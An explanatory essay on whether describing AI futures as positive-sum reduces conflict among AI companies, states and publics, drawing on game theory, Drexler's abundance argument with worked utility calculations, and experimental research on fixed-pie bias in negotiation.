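# Does describing AI futures as positive-sum reduce conflict?

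## What does it mean to call an AI future positive-sum?

Positive-sum framing describes a situation by stressing what everyone in it could gain, without changing what each party actually stands to gain or lose. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), executives, officials and writers use it when they argue that advanced AI could make everyone better off. Some expect this argument to calm disputes between AI companies, between states, and between either group and the public. The engineer Eric Drexler, for instance, has argued that the prospect of great abundance gives rivals less reason to fight. Others describe AI as a race that one side must win and the other must lose.

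*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) gives a clear example of the hopeful description. Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, said that AI might help make energy almost free, which would make fresh water plentiful through desalination and, over decades, open up mining in space. He called scarcity "a major source of conflict" and said he was thinking of "a world where it's not a zero-sum game anymore", at least for resources. Perrigo objected that land is finite and that someone would still amass the wealth from asteroids. Hassabis granted that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to address this.

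*America's AI Action Plan*, the US government's policy programme of July 2025, opens with the sentence "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In the next sentence, the government promises that winning will bring "a new era of human flourishing", along with prosperity and security for the American people. The plan therefore describes shared gains for Americans and a contest with other countries. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, described leading AI firms shifting within about two years from talking about benefits to all humanity to talking about a zero-sum struggle with China. Her essay relies on examples, chiefly an op-ed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, rather than a systematic count.

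### Growing the total and dividing it

"Zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a zero-sum situation, one party's gain always means an equal loss to others. Poker is the usual example, since the winners can take home only what the losers brought. A situation is positive-sum when the total can grow, so that all parties could gain. The definition doesn't guarantee that they will, because one party may take all the growth, or take even more and leave others with less than they had.

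Suppose two parties, A and B, hold 50 each, and a new technology raises the total from 100 to 150. Here are three ways they might divide the 150.

| Outcome (A/B) | Change for A | Change for B | Compared with 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75/75 | +25 | +25 | Pareto improvement |
| 55/95 | +5 | +45 | Pareto improvement |
| 45/105 | −5 | +55 | Potential Pareto improvement only |

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, compared with a stated baseline. Kanbur (2005) recounts in *Pareto's Revenge* that a school of economists in the 1930s held that economics gave them no way to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, so they felt entitled to call a change an improvement only if nobody lost. Both 75/75 and 55/95 qualify, and the test offers no way to choose between them. A prefers 75/75 and B prefers 55/95, and each can truthfully say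 that its own proposal leaves everybody better off.

If 150 is the most that the technology can yield, all three outcomes lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no party can gain more without another losing. Any split that gives A between 50 and 100 leaves neither party below its starting point, but within that range every extra unit for A comes out of B's share. The two parties therefore face a zero-sum division of a positive-sum gain. A dispute over how much each party gets, or over who decides, is a distributive conflict.

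They may also fail to reach 150. Suppose A and B must first settle how fast to introduce the technology and who will inspect it. If they meet halfway on both issues, each ends up with 65, for a total of 130. If A cares mainly about inspection and B mainly about speed, each can give way on the issue that matters less to it, and both reach 75. This is integrative bargaining, which is negotiation that raises the parties' combined gains, for instance by trading concessions on issues they value differently. It works because 65/65 lies inside the frontier. At 75/75, no trade can help one party without hurting the other.

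The political scientist Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, studied how states made rules for radio, telecommunications and satellites, and concluded that they had mostly argued over which point on the frontier to choose. Scholars of international agreements had instead looked for missed opportunities to make everyone better off. Where states needed only to avoid a result that all of them disliked, as in allocating radio frequencies before the 1970s, they settled with little conflict. Disputes grew sharper when the choice of rules favoured some states over others. These disputes usually began when new technology shifted power between states, and bargaining strength largely decided them. In radio broadcasting and in remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), power was unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, so no common rules emerged and the stronger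 states did as they pleased. Krasner's cases suggest that we can't simply infer peace from shared interests, because states disputed the terms of common rules for frequencies and telephone links even though all of them would have been worse off without such rules.

In the 45/105 outcome, B has gained 55 and A has lost 5, so B could repay A in full and still be 50 ahead. Economists call a change a potential Pareto improvement, or a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this test in 1939. Kaldor's example, Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. Kaldor thought an economist only had to show that full compensation was possible, and that whether the landowners should receive any was "a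 political question".

If B pays A the 5, the result is 50/100, an ordinary Pareto improvement, and the weaker test was unnecessary. If B keeps the money, A has lost, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* calls the mere possibility of compensation "a meager consolation". A speaker who calls 45/105 a future in which everyone *can* gain is right about the total, but a listener in A's position may take this as a promise about A's share.

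Feldman remarks that a Pareto improvement would win unanimous support. That holds if people compare the change only with the baseline and care only about their own share. If 75/75 is also possible, A has a reason to hold out against 55/95. People who would lose from a change have an even stronger reason to resist it. Kanbur imagines a reform that gives one poor person 100 and takes 30 from another equally poor person, for a net gain of 70. A redesign costing 10 would instead give each of them 30. The net gain falls to 60, but Kanbur prefers the redesign, in part because losers will use up resources resisting. If A and B each spend 10 fighting over the 45/105 split, they finish with 35 and 95, and 20 of the new wealth is gone. Kanbur also assumes that people fight harder over a unit of loss than over a unit of gain. If he is right, a reform with a smaller total gain and no losers may be the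 only one that can pass.

Whether an outcome counts as a gain also depends on the baseline. An outcome of 45 is a loss for A compared with today's 50. But if B can go ahead alone and leave A with 40, the same 45 is a gain of 5 over what A would otherwise get. Two people can agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree on whether it makes everyone better off, because one compares the outcome with the present and the other with a future in which a rival has built the technology anyway.

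The example also measures everything in one unit, which isn't possible in the real dispute. Feldman notes that adding up gains and losses poses no logical problem when there is only one good. But the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that with several goods, the compensation test can rank a change above the status quo and also rank the status quo above the change. People with a stake in AI care about income, jobs, military strength, safety and a say in decisions, and there is no agreed rate for converting one into another. A claim that AI is positive-sum is therefore usually about only some of these goods, as Hassabis's was about resources. A lead over a rival is zero-sum even if both sides grow richer, because only one of them can be ahead.

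### Changing the words, the beliefs or the payoffs

Framing is one of at least three easily confused ways to try to ease a dispute. If A already knows all the figures in the earlier 55/95 offer, a mediator can truthfully tell A that it will be 5 better off or that B will finish 40 ahead, and A will learn nothing from either statement. Choosing the first statement is framing, and any effect it has must come from directing A's attention to its own gain.

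Now suppose A wrongly believes the total is still 100, and so takes B's 95 to mean that only 5 remain. If someone shows A that the total has risen to 150, A may drop an objection that rested on the mistake, even though its payoff, meaning what it actually stands to receive, was 55 all along. Negotiation researchers call a related error the fixed-pie bias, which is the mistaken assumption that the other side's interests directly oppose one's own.

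If the offer is 45/105, neither of these will make up A's loss. B can do that by signing a binding promise to pay A 10, which changes the payoffs to 55/95. Pennsylvania has taken a similar approach to data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs. The news site ChinaTechNews reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) that Governor Josh Shapiro signed an order requiring developers who want state permits to make legally binding commitments on energy affordability, environmental protection and other matters. This is closer to B's promise than to an advertisement about local prosperity, which would not have changed residents' electricity bills.

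The sentence "everyone can gain from AI" may do any of these things, depending on who hears it and whether policy backs it. It is framing for a listener who already knew it. If it is true, it informs a listener who had thought gains for all were impossible. If a government says it and backs it with taxes and transfers, it announces a change in payoffs. If it persuades A that 45/105 leaves nobody worse off, it creates a false belief. An experiment that finds an effect from correcting a mistake therefore gives little evidence about people who have made no mistake.

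Describing AI in a certain way may also change the payoffs indirectly. Werner argues that the more Western speakers present AI as winner-take-all, the more pressure China feels to speed up, and that China's speed then seems to justify the Western effort. If so, the description changes what each side does, which in turn changes what each side has to lose. This mechanism is plausible, but Werner doesn't measure it.

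### Who is in dispute, and over what

AI companies compete for customers and government support, and they dispute the rules that might slow their work. States dispute who will lead in AI and what limits a leader should accept. At the White House in September 2026, China's president Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). States outside that rivalry have a different grievance. Vashistha (2026) points out in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested or governed. A larger total gain would not by itself give these states a say. Publics dispute what burdens AI will place on them and who will own the proceeds. Those burdens are often local, and communities in the United States have pushed back against data centres over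 electricity prices, water use and noise. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* describes state lawmakers introducing restrictions at a record pace.

### What would count as less conflict

With so many parties, "less conflict" can mean more agreements, larger joint gains, warmer attitudes, less protest, or less racing and fighting. Any of these can happen without the others.

A and B might sign the 65/65 deal within an hour. That would add one to the count of agreements but leave 20 units unclaimed, which a longer and more bad-tempered negotiation might have found. The 45/105 outcome captures the whole 150, the same joint gain as 75/75, but gives A a reason to protest. Attitudes and conduct can also differ. Two rivals may think well of each other and still race if each fears the consequences of slowing down alone.

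In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined a new dialogue with China on advanced AI, in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing models and inform each other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports no commitment to slow development. The dialogue is progress if measured by the number of agreements, but it has not yet measurably changed the race. Even so, a channel for reporting incidents may well prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which would reduce conflict in another way.

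Protest is the hardest of these measures to interpret. Suppose that A, left with 45, protests for a year and then stops. B may have paid it 10. A may have decided that further protest would cost more than the 5 it could hope to recover. B may have banned the protest, or a campaign may have persuaded A that it never lost anything. An observer who counts demonstrations sees the same fall in each case, but A is better off only if B paid. To learn whether A is satisfied, the observer has to find out what A received, what A believes, and whether A could still have objected.

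## Why might the prospect of abundance make rivals less willing to fight?

Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of abundance changes rivals' incentives, an argument he calls "Paretotopian goal alignment". "Paretotopia" is his word for the range of outcomes in which every party gains enormously. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Drexler (2018) asked what rivals should do if they expect to have a thousand times as many resources to divide. He argues there, and in a 2024 article with the same title, that if rivals saw what was coming, each would see fighting over the shares as a bad bet, even without becoming more generous.

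The argument has four premises. AI may multiply the world's resources by something like a thousand, soon enough to affect decisions people make now. Extra resources matter less to people the more they already have. An attempt to seize most of the gains could start a conflict that destroys them. The rivals understand all this before the growth arrives.

### A thousandfold increase

World output has typically grown by about 3.5% a year. At that rate, it takes about 12 years to grow by half and 200 years to grow a thousandfold, so governments have no reason to plan for thousandfold growth. Drexler expects AI to speed up growth by automating research, including the research that improves AI, and then production. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman similarly expects fast growth because software equivalent to billions or trillions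 of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs would replace the millions of humans in those roles.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that cheap human-level AI could raise world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years. They assume such AI will arrive and don't try to prove it. Drexler's factor of a thousand is an illustration, and a smaller factor might be enough. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if world output rose to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, 5% of it would pay everyone on earth $40,000 a year.

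The more the total grows, the less the weaker party has to fear from an unequal split. Suppose two parties each hold 0.5 of a total of 1. If the total grows to 1.5 and one party takes 90%, the other drops from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total grows to 1,000 and is split the same way, the other ends up with 100, which is 200 times what it had. Drexler thinks the stronger party also has less to gain from an unequal split, since an equal share of 500 would already give it most of what it could want from 900.

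### When a grab pays

Drexler's article represents this with logarithmic utility. Utility is a number for how much a party values an outcome, and under a logarithmic rule every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Under a linear rule, the second step would add a thousand times as much as the first.

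In the talk, Drexler said that "greed brings risk" and that, once a party allows for the risk, trying to take everything leaves it worse off on average. He gave no odds, but a few simple assumptions supply them. Let the total grow by a factor G. A fair split gives each side 0.5G. A successful grab gives the grabber 0.9G. A failed grab starts a conflict that wipes out the growth and leaves each side with the 0.5 it began with. If the chance of failure is q, a grab beats sharing under logarithmic utility when

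(1 − q) ln(0.9G) + q ln(0.5) > ln(0.5G)

which simplifies to

q < ln 1.8 / ln(1.8G).

The numerator is what a successful grabber gets beyond its fair share, and the denominator is how much better success is than failure. Growth raises only the denominator. Under linear utility, the corresponding limit is 0.4G / (0.9G − 0.5).

| Growth in the total | Grab pays if chance of failure is below (logarithmic) | Grab pays if chance of failure is below (linear) |
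|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 59% | 71% |
| 10 times | 20% | 47% |
| 100 times | 11% | 45% |
| 1,000 times | 8% | 44% |

With growth of 50%, a party with logarithmic utility should fight even if it is slightly more likely to lose than to win. With thousandfold growth, it should fight only if it is more than 92% sure of winning. Drexler's conclusion therefore holds for any party that isn't nearly certain of winning.

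The research organisation Forethought reached almost the same figure from a different starting point in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In its example, the United States and China each hold 10 units, and without a deal one will end up with 10,000 and the other with 1. If the odds are even and utility is logarithmic, the gamble is worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. Both sides prefer the equal split as long as each one's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

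Both calculations depend heavily on what a failed grab destroys. Suppose it destroys nothing and the rival takes 90%, leaving the grabber with 0.1G. The limit is then ln 1.8 / ln 9, or about 27%, whether the total grows by half or a thousandfold. Abundance discourages a grab only if the grabber risks losing that abundance. This risk is a reasonable assumption for a war between major powers, but less so for commercial rivalry, because a company that fails to dominate a market may still share in the growth of the economy around it.

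Fear of destruction can also deter rivals from fighting without any prospect of abundance. If a failed grab would leave each side with a tenth of its holdings, the highest risk of failure at which a grab is still worthwhile falls from 59% to 18% for growth of 50%, but only from 8% to 6% for thousandfold growth. So where war would already be ruinous, as between nuclear powers, the promise of new wealth adds less reason to keep the peace.

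### The gap that does not shrink

Drexler also makes the stronger claim that the difference between getting 50% and getting 90% comes to look small as the total grows. Pure logarithmic utility doesn't support this, because the difference in utility is ln(0.9G) − ln(0.5G) = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59 for any total G.

Drexler concedes the problem in a footnote. He observes that most people would be much more eager to double an income of $100,000 than a windfall of $100 million, although the two are equally valuable under a logarithmic rule. He concludes that the value of a prospect depends on the position from which a person judges it, and that 500 and 900 look much alike from today's position.

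This is plausible as psychology, and faster diminishing returns would give the same result. If holdings of x are worth −1/x, each doubling adds half as much value as the one before. The difference in value between 500 and 900 is then almost zero, and with thousandfold growth, a grab is worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below about 0.04%. But people's indifference to a second hundred million may partly reflect what money can buy today. New technology could give them more to buy, such as a much longer life.

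The argument from risk holds without the extra assumption. Under logarithmic utility, if the total grows by half, a fair split is worth 0.41 more than the starting point. A successful grab adds another 0.59, which more than doubles the gain. If the total grows a thousandfold, a fair split is worth 6.91 more than the starting point. A successful grab still adds only 0.59, less than a tenth of the gain from a fair split, and the grabber has to risk all 6.91 to get it.

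Drexler also assumes, in the footnote, that decision-makers face what amounts to a single choice about the whole expansion, and he says that a series of smaller choices would be different. A thousandfold expansion is roughly seventeen successive increases of 50%. A government that looks only one increase ahead faces the 59% limit each time and may never reach the point where restraint looks obviously better. Election cycles and quarterly results encourage people to look one step ahead.

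### Status, power and appetites without limit

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, notes that positional goods, whose value depends on how one ranks against others, stay scarce even when technology can supply almost anything else. Drexler replies that growth can preserve people's ranking. In his example, billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. This may satisfy people who want to keep their position, but it offers little to those who want a higher one.

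This calculation does not hold for a party that cares only about rank. A fair split leaves it level with its rival at 500 each, and a failed grab leaves them level at 0.5 each, which it considers just as good. A grab is therefore worth trying at any chance of success, however small. Few people care only about rank, and experiments can measure how much weight they do give to a rival's gains.

Drexler calls the desire for power over others "problematic" and doesn't claim that growth would cure it. Bostrom and colleagues are more hopeful about typical individuals, suggesting that most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. But those who rise to lead states and large companies may not be typical in this respect. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that automated surveillance and security could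 let a regime survive without the support of its public or of wider elites, which would allow its members to keep more of the country's output.

Even people who want only resources may keep wanting more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that very rich people will meet their easily satisfied wants and then spend the rest on whichever wants diminish most slowly. Those could be altruistic, but they could also include living twice as long, owning more galaxies as collector's items, or having more gigantic works of art than a rival. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion they could earn on their wealth. This is a little evidence that people keep wanting more, since great wealth hasn't made most billionaires generous, but it doesn't show that any of them would risk a fortune to double it.

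The linear column of the table covers an actor of this kind. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful scenarios posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that linear utility removes the calming effect of abundance. That is slightly too strong, since the limit does fall from 71% to 44%. But almost all of that drop comes from the first tenfold increase, and however large the total becomes, an actor with linear utility will gamble whenever it thinks its chance of success is better than about 56%. The survey also considers the reply that such actors still have reasons to trade and can be restrained by others while they hold only a small fraction of total power. It treats this reply as only partly convincing, because an actor that wants everything will eventually want what the others are using.

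### Security and the near-certain winner

A party that accepts 100 while its rival takes 900 is 200 times richer than before, but its rival has nine times as much. If the rival can turn its wealth into weapons, the 100 may not be safe. A party could therefore fight for a larger share to protect what it has, even if it isn't greedy.

Drexler answers that "defensive stability can be established despite asymmetric resource distribution", so one side's wealth need not threaten the other. His article states this conclusion without the supporting analysis. In the talk, he said the problem is that neighbours see as aggressive the weapons that their owners consider defensive, and that purely defensive systems would offer a way out. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* adds that advanced AI could quickly design and deploy such systems, along with ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.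 If he is right, unequal shares become much easier to accept. But if attack stays cheaper than defence, a thousandfold increase in resources also means many more weapons, and diminishing returns do little to reassure the weaker side.

The calculation also gives no reason for restraint to a party that can grab resources without much risk. Forethought measures the gain from a deal by taking the 10,000 units available and subtracting the guaranteed amounts that the two powers would accept in place of the gamble. At even odds, 98% of the total is left to share. When one side has a 90% chance of winning, 60% is left, and at 99% only 9% is left. In that last case, the stronger side will insist on at least 91% of the total. On average, the surplus shrinks as it becomes clearer who would win, so both powers do better to agree early, although they then need a way to hold the eventual leader to the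 agreement.

Drexler thinks the uncertainty will last. Neither side can be sure what its rival's AI can do, what new weapons will come from it, or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides. Uncertainty has become a larger part of his case. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his review of two years of articles, lists the pressure of uncertainty and better verification alongside the prospect of abundance. Uncertainty strengthens the argument from abundance, because abundance lowers the risk of failure that a party will accept, and uncertainty makes it harder to believe that the actual risk is below that level. But parties act on the odds as they see them, so the same arithmetic would favor an attack if a leader wrongly felt 95% sure of victory.

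### Before the abundance arrives

Rivals have to live through the transition to abundance before they can enjoy it. According to Fortune (2026), Demis Hassabis promises "radical abundance" but expects about a decade of turbulence first. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways people's shares could change in such a period. Wealth and power could become more concentrated, for example because AI replaces labour and more income goes to the owners of capital. They could also be reshuffled, so that a person's or a country's present position does little to predict its future one. Those who expect to lose from either change have reason to resist it, however large the eventual total.

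Rivals may also have reason to hurry. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* asks what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives, and describes this as possibly the most dangerous phase. Companies and states can build faster, spend less time on safety tests and buy up scarce chips. At each step the added risk of disaster may seem far below 8%, so a scramble needn't involve a single reckless bet like the one in the calculation.

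Drexler acknowledges in another footnote that he doesn't address the disruption. He regards it as inevitable in every future with very powerful technology, so he considers it irrelevant whether such a future is better than the present. He compares futures with advanced AI to one another, but someone who loses their livelihood during the disruption will probably compare the outcome with today.

### What a better description could change

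Drexler's argument is about real payoffs, so describing them differently can help only if people currently underrate the growth or the danger of fighting over it. In 2018 Drexler thought they did, and he told his audience that there was no overlap between the technologies serious policymakers found credible and those that were realistic given physics and engineering.

His remedy was mostly information and preparation. He wanted researchers to start from possibilities that officials already took seriously, such as very cheap solar power and wider automation, and work out policies that would suit the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. Unofficial talks between countries could produce draft agreements. When events discredited the old assumptions, institutions would have plans ready, and each would know that the others knew about them. *Coercive Cooperation*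 (2025) also discusses institutional inertia and the failure to recognise new options, which Drexler considers bigger obstacles than the technology.

Suppose a government expects the total to grow by half and thinks a grab has a 30% chance of failing. Under logarithmic utility, it should grab. If someone convinces it that the total will grow a thousandfold, it should share, because grabbing is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 8%. A government with linear utility will grab in either case, and the higher forecast raises the extra amount it could win by grabbing from 0.6 to 400.

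Hassabis and the US government already promise great prosperity from AI, so it is harder to say who underrates the prospects today. If companies and governments still race, telling them about the wealth again is unlikely to stop them. They may be less aware of how much they would lose in a failed bid for dominance, the part of Drexler's argument that speakers omit when they talk only about abundance.

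## Do negotiators overlook gains they could share?

Drexler's remedy assumes that rivals fail to see how much they could gain together. Psychologists can test whether people miss shared gains by staging a negotiation, setting both sides' payoffs, and comparing the deal they strike with the best one available. Most people enter these experiments believing that the other side wants the opposite of what they want. Many drop this belief within minutes, and those who keep it tend to earn less.

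The distinction behind this research comes from labour relations. According to *Increasing Integrative Negotiation in European Organizations Through Trustworthiness and Trust*, Richard Walton and Robert McKersie in 1965 separated integrative bargaining between unions and employers from the distributive process of dividing limited resources, such as pay or working hours. They noted that most people regarded the distributive process as "the dominant activity".

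They also proposed two ways to reach high joint gains, according to *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021). The parties can tell each other accurately how much they value each issue, or discuss several issues together instead of settling them one at a time. Pruitt and Lewis were studying both methods by 1975. Roger Fisher and William Ury brought the general idea to a mass audience in 1981 with *Getting to YES*. Mondaq's *A primer on successful negotiation* calls it arguably the most influential book ever written on negotiation, and contrasts its approach with an earlier view of negotiation as a contest for the largest share.

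### What a trade is worth

Suppose A and B must settle two issues. Getting its way on issue 1 is worth 80 to A, and getting its way on issue 2 is worth 20. For B, these values are reversed. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 40 + 10 = 50. If A gets its way on issue 1 and B gets its way on issue 2, each gets 80.

Now suppose A has the fixed-pie bias. Pietroni et al. (2008) explain that negotiators who lack information about the other side tend to assume it wants the same things they do and values them the same way. A therefore thinks B also values issue 1 at 80 and issue 2 at 20.

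| Deal | A gets | B gets | What A thinks B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A takes issue 1, B takes issue 2 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| A takes issue 2, B takes issue 1 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A takes both | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A assumes that the two sides' scores add up to 100 in every deal. A would like to take issue 1 and leave issue 2 to B, but may never suggest this because it expects B to be insulted. If B suggests it, A will think it has won 80 to 20, although B is just as pleased with the deal.

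Even after the trade gives each side the issue it cares about most, the two can still disagree over who gets what. A can ask for part of issue 2, and each point A gains that way takes four from B. But each side now starts from 80 points instead of 50.

People can also miss gains when they don't disagree at all. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a hypothetical company that wants more staff training to make work more flexible, while its employees want more training to make their jobs safer. An employee who assumes that management will object may ask for less training than both sides want. If the full programme is worth 20 to each side and they settle for half of it, each side loses 10.

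### What people assume and how quickly they learn

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies of how accurately negotiators judged each other's interests. Most participants expected the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. They learned about the possible joint gains while negotiating, mostly within the first few minutes. Those who learned early earned more than those who learned late.

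*Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), a book chapter by the same researchers, looked more closely at timing. Participants gave numerical estimates and ratings, and the researchers recorded what they said when thinking aloud. Participants' beliefs after the first five minutes of negotiation predicted how well they did, but their beliefs beforehand did not. Expecting a zero-sum contest therefore seems to do little harm if the conversation soon corrects the expectation. This casts doubt on whether optimistic speeches about AI would improve later negotiations, because a speech mostly changes what people believe before they start.

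Accuracy and profit are correlated, but the correlation alone can't show how much of the profit came from better beliefs. A negotiator whose counterpart talks openly will probably both understand more and earn more.

Thompson and Hastie distinguished between failing to see that the two sides have different priorities and failing to see that they want the same thing. These errors appeared to be unrelated. A substantial number of negotiators missed interests that were completely compatible and settled for worse agreements as a result. Bazerman describes a simulation by Thompson in which pairs negotiated eight issues and both sides had the same preference on two of them. In 39% of pairs, the negotiators failed on at least one of those two issues to agree on the outcome they both preferred. Even negotiators who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side on that issue.

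Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that lose-lose agreements were pervasive. People sometimes accepted a worse outcome even when they realised that their interests were compatible, so correcting a false belief would not have helped them.

Practice helps negotiators make trades more than it helps them recognise shared interests. Thompson, in *The influence of experience on negotiation performance*, found that negotiators who had learned to trade across issues in one task could also do so in different situations, but their ability to recognise shared interests remained markedly limited. A likely reason is that negotiators get no feedback when they miss a shared interest. A negotiator who offers a concession on one issue sees the other side respond, but one who never asks for a full training programme won't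 discover that the other side would have agreed to it.

Researchers have disagreed about whether negotiators miss shared gains because they reason correctly from poor information or because they misread good information. In the example, B may never mention that it cares most about issue 2, or B may say so and A may dismiss it as a bluff. *"Fixed pie" a la mode* (Pinkley, Griffith and Northcraft, 1995) reports two experiments in which fixed-pie expectations led to poor agreements in both ways. Publishing accurate information about what each side wants should therefore recover some of the lost gains, but people who expect a fixed pie will misread part of that information.

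Bazerman quotes a Cold War example of such reasoning. Congressman Floyd Spence argued that the Russians would accept a nuclear arms treaty only if it served their interests, and that if it did, "it can't be in our best interest". The premise is sensible, but the conclusion follows only if arms control is zero-sum. Both countries could have gained from a lower risk of war.

People also misjudge gains in disputes over a single price, where there are no other issues to trade. In the three studies of *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*, Richard Larrick and George Wu found that negotiators consistently underestimated the bargaining zone, which is the range of prices that both sides would accept. The negotiators therefore overestimated the share of it they had won. The Program on Negotiation's *A Worse Deal than You Think* gives the example of Jill, who would take as little as $2,300 for her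 car and sells it for $2,450. She guesses that the buyer would have paid at most $2,500, so she thinks she got $150 of a possible $200. If the buyer would really have paid $2,700, she got $150 of a possible $400.

Larrick and Wu's explanation doesn't require anyone to start out pessimistic. Suppose two sellers face this buyer, and one guesses his limit at $2,500 and the other at $2,900. Their average guess, $2,700, is correct. The first seller asks for $2,500, gets it and never learns that the buyer would have paid more. The second asks for $2,900, is refused and lowers the guess to $2,700. The average guess is now $2,600, because only the seller who guessed too high learned of the error.

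### More people and more issues

AI disputes involve organisations rather than individuals. *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team. Teams exchanged more information, judged the other side's interests more accurately, and found more trades and shared interests. Experiments on individuals may therefore overstate how many shared gains a government delegation would miss. But teams of friends judged the other side's interests less accurately than teams of non-friends and reached fewer integrative agreements, so a close-knit leadership group may lose some of this advantage.

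There is conflicting evidence on negotiations with more than two parties. *The “fixed” pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations* (Kern, Brett and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies in which people in multiparty negotiations had weaker fixed-pie beliefs than people negotiating in pairs. They also used more integrative strategies, and their agreements were as efficient as those of pairs. In an earlier experiment with 182 participants, reported in *Is bigger better* (Traavik, 2011), groups of four had a stronger fixed-pie bias than pairs. The groups also had worse economic results and were less satisfied, although they shared more information about their priorities.

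Kern and colleagues have the stronger evidence on beliefs because they ran several studies and included their own unpublished results to get a conservative estimate of the effect. Both sets of results show that weaker bias is not enough to make large groups outperform pairs. Kern and colleagues' multiparty negotiators started with less bias than the pairs but only matched their performance.

Adding issues creates more possible trades but gives negotiators more to keep track of. *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake* (Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 38,063 negotiations to see which effect was larger. Adding issues made no significant difference to joint gains up to three issues, and each issue beyond the third tended to reduce them. A negotiation over AI could easily include testing, chips, military use, incident reports and access to models. These findings suggest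 that with a long agenda, negotiators may miss the best trades even when they are looking for them.

### What correcting the mistake achieves

The best evidence that people can correct the bias comes from two experiments in *Unfixing the fixed-pie* (2000). The experimenters held some negotiators accountable for how they negotiated, which gave them a reason to form an accurate view of the situation. In face-to-face talks, these negotiators had weaker fixed-pie beliefs than the others and reached more integrative agreements. In the second experiment, the experimenters held constant the information that the parties exchanged, and accountable negotiators still processed it more carefully and revised their beliefs more.

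These negotiators worked out that the situation was positive-sum without being told, because they expected to have to account for their conduct. Leaders in AI disputes answer to voters, boards or investors, but are often judged on whether they win rather than on whether they understand the other side. The experiments give little reason to expect the same benefit from that kind of accountability.

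Negotiators can also find trades without trusting each other, by making offers that cover several issues. In the two-issue example, A could offer B two packages, each worth 80 to A. In the first, A takes all of issue 1 and B takes all of issue 2. In the second, A takes three quarters of issue 1 and all of issue 2. The first is worth 80 to B and the second only 5. When B picks the first, A learns what B cares about, though neither side has disclosed its priorities. Bazerman recommends presenting several offers at once for this reason.

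Earlier studies of package offers had mixed results. Yao and colleagues found one in which negotiators who made more of these offers had lower joint gains, one in which they had higher gains and one with no significant relationship. In their own meta-analysis, frequent package offers predicted higher joint gains, even after allowing for how much information the parties shared directly. They then found that senior managers with low trust made more package offers than those with high trust, and an experiment confirmed that low trust caused people to make more of them. Managers who considered packages as a whole, instead of issue by issue, understood the other side better and reached higher joint gains.

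These results are encouraging for rivals such as the United States and China, because they suggest that changing the procedure can recover missed gains even if the relationship does not improve. They also weaken the case for starting with friendlier language. Yao and colleagues point out that most earlier research on trust and negotiation used Western participants, who tend to trust others more, which may explain why researchers paid so much attention to openness.

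A positive attitude may not be enough to improve results. *Mindset-Oriented Negotiation Training (MONT)* proposes training people out of a "distributive mindset", which it associates with the fixed-pie bias, distrust and a readiness to see others as foes. *Value-focused negotiation versus integrative mindset* (Henke, 2023) tested whether people's scores on a scale of integrative mindset predicted how well they negotiated in a simulated labour dispute, and found no significant effect on any of its measures. This was one doctoral experiment, and it measured the mindset instead of changing it, so training might still work. But the result is a reason not to treat agreement with positive-sum ideas as evidence that someone can find positive-sum deals.

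These benefits all concern joint gain. Whether a better understanding also leads to more agreements depends on what the parties could get without an agreement. If A and B would each get 30 by walking away, they will accept the 50/50 split, and because of the bias each ends up with 30 points less than in the 80/80 trade. If each would get 60 by walking away, they will refuse the split and agree only if they find the trade. A company that expects to do well alone is in the second position, so it may reject every halfway compromise on safety rules and still accept a good trade.

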